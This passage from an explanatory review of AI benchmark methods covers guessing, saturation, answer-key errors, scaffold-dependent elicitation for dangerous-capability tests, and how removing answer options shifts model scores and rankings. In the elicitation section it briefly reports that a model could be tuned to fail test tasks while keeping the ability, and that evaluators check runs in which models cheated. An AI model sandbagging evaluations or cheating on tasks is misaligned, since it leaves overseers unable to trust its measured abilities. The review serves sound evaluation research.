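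Repetition also reduces the effect of lucky guesses, and closed answers make it easy. Someone guessing among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of getting four questions in a row right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions in groups of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four.

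### Informed hunches

Long answers prevent blind guessing, but a model can still reach one without understanding why it is right. For example, there are 83,621,143,489,848,422,977 ways to cover a 2-by-96 board with dominoes. A solver who counts the coverings for lengths one to six gets 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two, and the solver can extend this pattern to 96 with a few lines of code, without proving that it holds. FrontierMath gives models a Python environment, so they can work this way whenever a problem allows it.

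*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls guess-proofing a partial defence because the grader never checks how the model got its answer. Some problems also have answers that are easier to guess than others. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, one contributor describes guess-proofing as a critical constraint when writing problems, but says that another, Daniel Litt, admitted he hadn't fully absorbed it.

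The post notes that OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, but as far as its author knew, the model couldn't solve any recent olympiad problem. The author suspected that questions with numerical answers often test different skills from proofs, but still thought the scores were useful for comparing models, and the argument from ranking depends only on that. The gap with olympiad proofs also closed quickly, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores that July.

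A wrong answer key causes the opposite problem. Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in about one in 20 of the FrontierMath problems they rechecked. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer, so a model could reason well and still be marked wrong.

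### Where the two tests stand now

FrontierMath's first three tiers were meant to last for years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls that models were expected to score no more than 5%, but they reached 10% to 25% within months. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, but the model's scores were not significantly different on problems withheld from OpenAI along with their solutions. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

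Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the same model scored 3% on 68 open problems that require a proof in Lean. The format can't explain all of this difference, because no human had solved those problems.

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam at launch was 13.4%. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports 46.9% without tools for Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer among the newest models. In February 2026, *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranked the exam first among benchmarks for its ability to separate models, its remaining headroom and how widely developers use it. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the replacement is a set of 1,000 questions from the exam without answer options. A model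 grades each answer against the reference.

A test is saturated once the best models all score close to 100%. It can no longer rank them, so people who rely on rankings need a harder test.

### What would defeat this defence

The defence would fail if removing the answer options often changed the ranking of models with clearly different scores. Reversals between models with similar scores would weaken it less, since any test produces some of those.

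The case would also fail if closed-answer scores predicted real work poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees. This result concerns the models' level of ability, which defenders already accept that closed tests can get wrong. It would be more damaging if the models at the top of the index did no better work than those below them.

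Even then, closed tests might help diagnose failures. Epoch AI argues that when a model fails a long practical task, a reasoning test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause.

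## The case that models tested without good scaffolds are underrated

A test that mismeasures models' ability can still rank them. It is less useful for judging whether a model could break into a company's network, because that depends on the model's absolute ability. People who stress elicitation, many of whom test models for dangerous abilities, think benchmark scores often understate that ability.

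Their argument starts with how people use models. A programmer is likely to run a model inside a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it can search the project's files, run commands and keep a to-do list. A test without these aids measures a set-up that few programmers would choose. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

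### Scores as lower bounds

An evaluator learns more from a model's successes than from its failures. A model that finds a security flaw without outside hints has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model didn't find the flaw with the tools, prompt and time it was given.

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of scaffolds that someone could realistically build. The best score the model could reach is then

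$$C(M) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} B(M,H).$$

Any single score $B(M,H)$ is a lower bound on $C(M)$, what the model can do. The elicitation gap is $C(M) - B(M,H)$. Trying another scaffold can only raise this bound or leave it unchanged.

This reasoning holds only if the scores are sound. Memorised answers and grading bugs can raise a score above what the model could achieve on new tasks. Luck can too, especially if an evaluator tries thirty scaffolds on a short test and reports only the best result.

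### Why safety evaluators worry most about low scores

A developer may spend money on safeguards it didn't need if a test overstates its model's hacking ability. But testing the model without a scaffold can understate that ability and falsely reassure the developer, who may then release the model without safeguards and leave its users to discover the ability.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), says that avoiding such underestimates is a key priority. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, says the compute used to train leading models has doubled every six to ten months. At that rate, a five-fold increase takes at least 14 months, and a twenty-fold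 increase can take three and a half years.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives three reasons to measure what a model could do after some improvement. First, anyone who steals a model or downloads an open one can train it further. Second, even if the model never leaves the developer's servers, users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators didn't think of. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

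The right amount of elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. AISI considers how much technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power different attackers have. An amateur might only type questions into a chat window, while a well-funded group could build a system of cooperating agents. The relevant score for a model can therefore differ between kinds of attacker.

### How METR elicits abilities

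METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task causes problems on another. A model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens before it finishes.

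Evaluators first work through these failures on a set of development tasks. They stop once they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, they can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures that they tried to fix during development but could not still count as failures.

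Counting failed runs as successes makes the score an estimate of what a better set-up would achieve, so it is no longer strictly a lower bound. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar process in current use. Staff choose a scaffold on a small development set and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

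*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calls METR's results "a reasonable lower bound" on what the models can do. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models in the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. It also used little computing power during the runs. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so a user could have spent several times as much on those tasks and still saved money.

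### How large the gap has been

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, or roughly 165 of the 500 bugs. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%, or 311 bugs. A safety rule with a threshold of 50% would have flagged the model only on the higher score.

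Some of that difference came from the people who built the better scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds often use more computing power and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing test cases. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. *Frontier Lag* reports that by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a published score of 80.8%, much closer to the higher forecast. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. A small published gap may therefore mean only that little work has gone into scaffolds for that benchmark.

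The gap can also disappear when the simple scaffold is good enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding tools with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before each step. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

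METR didn't find this very surprising, because people usually check in on these products' work, while its own tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, even though no user was present.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in another scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, but on METR's tasks Claude Code had no measurable advantage over a different scaffold. Testing a model without the commercial product doesn't necessarily underrate it. But differences between scaffolds haven't disappeared, since Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found gaps of up to 28 points with a newer Claude model.

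### What academic papers test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for underrating in 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared each paper's main model with the best one available when the tests were run. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a major new model generation adds about 12 points.

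Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical lag is therefore uncertain, though it was positive under every assumption tested.

This lag comes from testing older or cheaper models, so it doesn't show how much a better scaffold would have added. The audit's evidence on scaffolds is about what papers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of 4,766 papers. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of those that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had any. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure was due to the model or the set-up. Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI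 in general.

The audit also illustrates how a score on SWE-bench Verified might fall from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools. This drop isn't a measured elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other results and the three measured steps also involve a change of model.

In the audit, papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models 0.29 points closer to the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, though the difference was not statistically significant. This goes against the idea that outdated models explain negative findings. If they did, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available.

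### What the rules require

European regulators have adopted much of the elicitation view. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) defines model elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so evaluators can accurately measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". The code's definition of a model includes versions with different tools and versions with few or no safety measures.

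Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the main duty, which is in Appendix 3.2 of the code. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Such methods include more computing power during the test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

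The safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the planned start of enforcement.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies reported about elicitation. Google DeepMind described 10 to 50 attempts per task in cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI up to 12. OpenAI also mentioned custom training and scaffolds, but didn't specify which tests used them. Anthropic tested for weapons-related abilities with versions of its model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported nothing about elicitation, though they may have done some without publishing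 it.

A rule that requires adequate elicitation is hard to enforce if nobody can tell what counts as adequate. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. It adds that many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present.

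### Where elicitation should stop

Critics object that the best achievable score has no natural limit. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes a scaffold that stores the answers to the test, $C(M)$ is 100% for every model. Few people would count that scaffold, but many others fall between it and a plain command line. A developer can add a hint for each failure, as in the earlier spreadsheet example, until the scaffold contains most of the solution and the score depends mainly on how long the developer spent adding hints.

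One reply is to allow only general-purpose scaffolds. For its first time-horizon paper, METR used no task-specific prompts or scaffolds, except for a simple prompt on a set of very short tasks. Triframe shows how a scaffold can help without being designed for a specific task. Before each action, the model writes a plan, suggests three commands using the plan and three without it, and scores all six twice. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average score. The commands all come from the model, so if all six are bad, Triframe has to run a bad one.

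Evaluators can also tune the scaffold on tasks separate from the test tasks, as METR does. If the model then scores much higher on these development tasks than on the test tasks, the scaffold may be overfitted. This check catches solutions stored in the scaffold, but it can miss a scaffold that helps with only one kind of task.

METR's guidelines also say that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat shouldn't lower the total score. This rule makes sense in a safety test, where a developer may want its model to look harmless. But a developer advertising its model wants a high score, and the rule would let it repeat only the runs that went badly.

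Another reply is to state the effort behind the score, such as two engineers working for three weeks with ten attempts per task, instead of trying to establish the model's maximum score. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score.

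## How much scores and rankings change when answer options are removed

Researchers can measure how much a list of options adds to a score by removing either the question or the options. If they remove the question, any accuracy above chance comes from the options alone. Most models score lower when they have to produce an answer without the options, but the published drops range from about 11 points to more than 40, and part of each drop is unrelated to ability.

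### Options without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, that beat chance on TruthfulQA and other tests without seeing the questions. When a benchmark had no training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
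| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag is a selection of questions from an older test, HellaSwag, intended partly to remove this weakness. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and even higher on GoldenSwag.

These scores measure how much information the options leak, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Raman and colleagues let models without such training reason at length about the options, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance.

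Stronger models can score far higher than weaker ones from the answer options alone on some material. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random order, and removed the question from the set if Haiku chose the right answer at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

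The options in this exam are complete statements about the law, so a model that knows the law can often spot the true one without seeing the question. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the legal term. Picking the right option here takes legal knowledge. Ovcharov found no evidence that the models had memorised the published answers. On another law benchmark, LEXam, the options are references such as "i and iii", and models that saw only the options scored at chance.

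A choice-only score can also be above chance because the model favors one answer letter and that letter is correct more often than chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered exam by answering A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions.

### How answer matching works

Answer matching uses a second model to grade free responses to questions with a single right answer. This model receives the question, the response and the correct option from the original test, and checks whether the response means the same as that option. In the entropy question described earlier, "the total doesn't change" would match the correct option of zero, but 2.89 J/K wouldn't. The score is the share of responses that match. The second model can be small because it doesn't need to solve the problem.

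Chandak and colleagues checked several grading methods against reliable marks using Scott's $\pi$, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

$p_o$ is the share of questions on which two sets of marks agree, $q$ is the share marked correct, averaged over both sets, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each mark half of the answers correct would agree on half of them by chance. For these graders, $\pi$ is 0.26 if they agree on 63% of the answers and 0.97 if they agree on 98.5%.

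The first experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where a program can reliably check free responses.

| How the model was graded | Agreement with the program ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
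| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements over ordinary multiple choice, the model got the question right with the options and wrong without them.

Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.26 comes from the experiment's design. Answer matching grades the same response that the program checked, while multiple choice makes the model answer again from a different prompt. A model may get a problem right on one prompt and wrong on another for reasons unrelated to the options. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but $\pi$ was only 0.43. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that answer matching grades accurately, but it doesn't measure how much the options inflate the overall score.

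Most MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond answers are in words, so a program can't grade them reliably. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses on each benchmark, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators and averaging more than a minute per response. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had only one right answer. Both graders judged that 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions met these conditions. On those questions, larger models that compared responses with the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the errors by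 the strongest ones were wrong answers marked as right.

Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, which weakens the argument for using multiple choice to save money. Models wrote longer responses when given options because they often tried again if their first result wasn't listed. The extra text cost about as much as the matching, or more.

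Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores to help identify models that do well only under answer matching.

### Measuring exploitation

Some of the gain from options is blind guessing, which a formula can remove. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

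$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k},$$

where $A_{MC}$ is a model's accuracy with $k$ options and $A_{FT}$ is its accuracy in free response. Suppose a model scores 60% in free response and 90% with four options. Blind guessing alone would raise the 60% to 70%, as in the earlier example. The remaining 20 points are exploitation: $(0.90 - 0.25) - 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.20$.

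Raman and colleagues tested all 27 of their models with and without answer options, on questions whose free responses a program could grade. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they started reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. After a correction for guessing, nearly every model still did better with options. Picking the option closest to their own result explained only part of this advantage. Reasoning models did so on only about 23% of the questions they got right with the options and wrong without them.

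The formula can understate exploitation by the strongest models because no score can exceed 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free response, so even a perfect score with four options would give it an exploitation of only 17 points.

Raman and colleagues also varied when the options appeared. Multiple choice was a good proxy, as noted earlier, when models finished reasoning before they saw the options and then replied with a single letter. Most reasoning models can't do this, but users can switch off reasoning in the Qwen3 models once the options appear. To isolate the benefit of seeing question and options together, they calculated

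$$E_{Q} = (A_{MC} - A_{options}) - \left(A_{first} - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

where $A_{options}$ is the score from the options alone. $A_{first}$ is the score when reasoning came first, with credit for any question the model also got right in free response. A positive result means that the options helped the model reason about the question, beyond what they leaked by themselves. It was positive for all but one of the models tested this way, and largest for the Qwen3 models.

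### When the right option is missing

A model that has worked out the answer should choose "none of the above" when that answer isn't listed. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option in every question with "none of the above". It replaced the right answer in one question out of $k$, where $k$ is the number of options, and a distractor in the rest, so it was correct as often as any other option. When models reasoned before seeing the altered list, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the original list.

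The models weren't simply drawn to the new option. When the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above", it was right 85% of the time, but it chose that option on only 58% of the questions where it was the correct answer. When the question was hidden, however, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, often because they suspected a trick question.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them. On those 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues took this as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But medical exams often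 ask for the best available option, so a model that can identify the ideal treatment may choose the second-best one when the ideal one isn't listed. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

Newer models still choose wrong options when the right one is missing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option, penalised wrong choices and let models abstain. On questions that each model could reliably solve in the original format, the rate of choosing an invalid option was 10.2% for GPT-5, 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano.

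When the right answer is removed, how often models still pick an option depends heavily on how the test lets them reply that none is right. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave models five questions about the same passage with one shared list of options, and removed two of the five right answers from the list. The instructions allowed "none" as a reply. Seven of eight open-weight models still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the questions whose answer was missing. When the same questions came one at a time, with "none of these" printed among the options, those seven models chose one of the other options for only 38% to 56% of them. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from a tendency to pick from whatever options are listed.

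### The gap in 2026 models

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports results for twelve models on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. The average score was 82.3% with four options and 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least 24 points. The two models specialised in medicine, both versions of Google's MedGemma, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. In one condition, the models chose among four options, and in the other they wrote a short program whose output was the answer. After a correction for guessing, the models scored 20 to 39 points higher with options, or 12 to 27 points higher on the problems with sound answer keys.

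Ran and colleagues correct for guessing with the older exam formula, which gives larger numbers than $E$. With four options, their gap is exactly $E$ divided by 0.75. The table uses $E$ for both studies. For atmospheric science, it includes only the problems with sound answer keys.

| Test and model | With options | Without options | Exploitation ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, average of twelve models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 19 points |
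| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 79.8% | 12 points |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 69.0% | 9 points |
| Atmospheric science, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 90.0% | 60.0% | 20 points |

By this measure, options added about 9 to 20 points beyond blind guessing. That is a large effect, but well below the raw drops.

### Other explanations for the gap

Many multiple-choice questions can't be properly answered without their options. One of the medical questions reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about this tooth are true, so a model that sees no options can only guess which one the examiner had in mind. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 questions when they removed the options, so an unknown part of their 31-point drop comes from questions like this. Chandak and colleagues' graders rejected more than a third of the questions they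 reviewed on each benchmark, even after a first filter had removed over half of MMLU-Pro.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, though. On the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders accepted, scores still fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model got only about 60%.

Strict grading could also make free responses look worse. Ran and colleagues checked this by accepting answers within 20% of the reference value instead of 5%, which raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points. In the medical study, an independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 25 answers that the grading model had rejected and agreed with every rejection. With a sample that small, up to 11% of all rejections could be wrong. An error rate of 11% would account for about 5 or 6 of the 31 points.

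*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) graded free responses to news questions with three graders and used the most favourable result. Multiple-choice scores were still higher than free-response scores, by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. These gaps include any points gained by blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

Faulty answer keys explain part of the gap between scores with and without options. Ran and colleagues found problems in 19 of the 67 templates behind their questions. If the key is wrong, a model that calculates the correct value without options loses the mark. When options are given and that value isn't among them, the model may choose the closest one, which can be the keyed answer. Removing the faulty templates cut the gap by half for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about 40% for GPT-5.5 and by 30% for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

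Programming skill is another possible confound in the atmospheric study. On a separate set of 436 problems, general-purpose models' scores differed by at most about three points between writing programs and answering in prose, so programming skill explains little of the gap for models that can code. Ran and colleagues treat the measured gap for Qwen-2.5-72B, the weakest model in the comparison, as an upper bound.

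### What happens to the rankings

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options also changed how some models ranked, which is harder for defenders of closed-answer tests to accept than lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably in the ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama-4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM fell. Several smaller commercial models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, perhaps because their developers had optimised them for chat. Some of the changes were statistically significant.

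In the atmospheric results, DeepSeek-V4-flash and GPT-5.5 swapped places when the options were removed. On the full set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash led by 88.1% to 80.1% with options but trailed by 45.8% to 53.0% without them, under the generous 20% margin. Faulty answer keys don't explain the reversal, since it also occurred on the problems that were sound. None of the other 14 pairs among the six models changed order. Rankings were less stable on image questions, where Rosenthal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings.

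Studies disagree on whether options help strong or weak models more. In the medical study, each company's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points on average with options and by 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew for all six companies. The news study also found the largest gaps between scores with and without options for the weakest models. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, found the opposite. Six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reasoned about GPQA-Diamond questions without the options, and GPT-4o then picked the option that best fitted each model's reasoning. The difference between the best and worst scores shrank from 37.4 points to 12.1. Phi-4, the best model with options, fell from 58.1% to 47.5%, while Llama 3.1-8B, the worst, rose from 20.7% to 35.3%.

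This design may favour weak models. Llama's original score was already close to chance, so it could not fall much further. GPT-4o was also given the options, and could have picked a plausible one when the reasoning did not lead to an answer. The medical and news studies never reintroduced the options, so they are better evidence of how models compare in free response.

### Whether harder distractors help

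Test makers often respond to high scores by adding more or better distractors. Using ten options, as MMLU-Pro does, lowers the chance level but doesn't necessarily reduce how much the options reveal about the answer. From the options alone, Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. Raman and colleagues' untrained models mostly found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU, but reasoning models handled its distractors better than other models did. The extra distractors therefore make the options harder for some models to exploit, but still leave patterns that a trained model can find.

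*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested harder distractors on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to make them smaller. Pruning damages free response more than multiple choice. In one comparison, 27.2% of the questions showed this pattern with ordinary distractors and 26.5% with harder ones. But the harder distractors were just spelled more like the right answer, which doesn't necessarily make them tempting.

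Ovcharov also rewrote the distractors in the Ukrainian exam, and accuracy from the options alone fell to 16.8%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the options still reveal a little about the answer. Someone who ruled out the model's preferred option and guessed among the other three would score 27.7%.

Eltahir and colleagues found an easier way to get better distractors. They pool the options of several related questions and have the model assign one option to each question. Five four-option questions, for example, share a list of 20. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list did not cause these drops, because every text model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice when the researchers replaced all the distractors with right answers to unrelated questions.

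Pooling makes ruling out a few bad options less effective, and the strongest model's score fell very little. But the right answer is still on the list, so a model can score well by recognising an answer it couldn't have produced, and better distractors can't remove that advantage. The models also used little or no reasoning, so the results may differ in normal use.

### What would settle the size of the effect

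No study so far has tested current models on questions that people have checked for use without options. Chandak and colleagues checked their questions carefully but tested models from 2025 or earlier. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models but did not filter their questions. Ran and colleagues removed faulty answer keys but reported results on the clean set for only three models, in one field. None of the three groups tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

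A better experiment would run the newest models with full reasoning on the same questions in both formats. Experts would first confirm that each question has one right answer without its options and that the answer key is correct. The questions would be new, because familiar ones could make the drop in scores look smaller. In the medical study, models lost 25.5 points on questions they could reconstruct from the options alone and 32.6 points on the rest.

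The experiment would also need enough questions to measure the drop in scores precisely. If a quarter of the answers change between right and wrong when researchers remove the options, and most of those go from right to wrong, the standard error of the drop is about 4 points with 126 questions and 1.5 points with 1,000. Researchers would also have to run each format several times, because two models with close scores can swap ranks between runs even when the format stays the same.

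## How much of a score can be had by guessing and searching

Removing the answer options stops a model from recognising the right answer, but the model can still guess it. If every answer to a test is a whole number below 1,000, a system with enough attempts will find the right one. How much this adds to a score depends on the number of possible answers, the number of attempts, and how the system chooses which attempt to keep.

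### Counting attempts

Evaluators usually estimate pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, from a larger number of samples. If a model gave $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them were correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose a model gave ten answers and two were correct. There are 120 ways to draw three of the ten, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. Using the 20% success rate directly, as $1 - 0.8^3$, gives 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems.

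If a question has $M$ equally likely answers, $k$ different blind guesses include the right one with probability $k/M$. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that many developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so $M$ is 1,000.

| Different guesses | Four options | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.4% |
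| 100 | – | 10% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% |

A model that knows a share $p$ of the answers and makes $k$ different guesses at each of the rest, from $M$ possible answers, would score $p + (1-p)k/M$ on average. If it knows 40% of the answers, a second guess raises its score on four-option questions from 55% to 70%, but raises its score on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, only from 40.06% to 40.12%.

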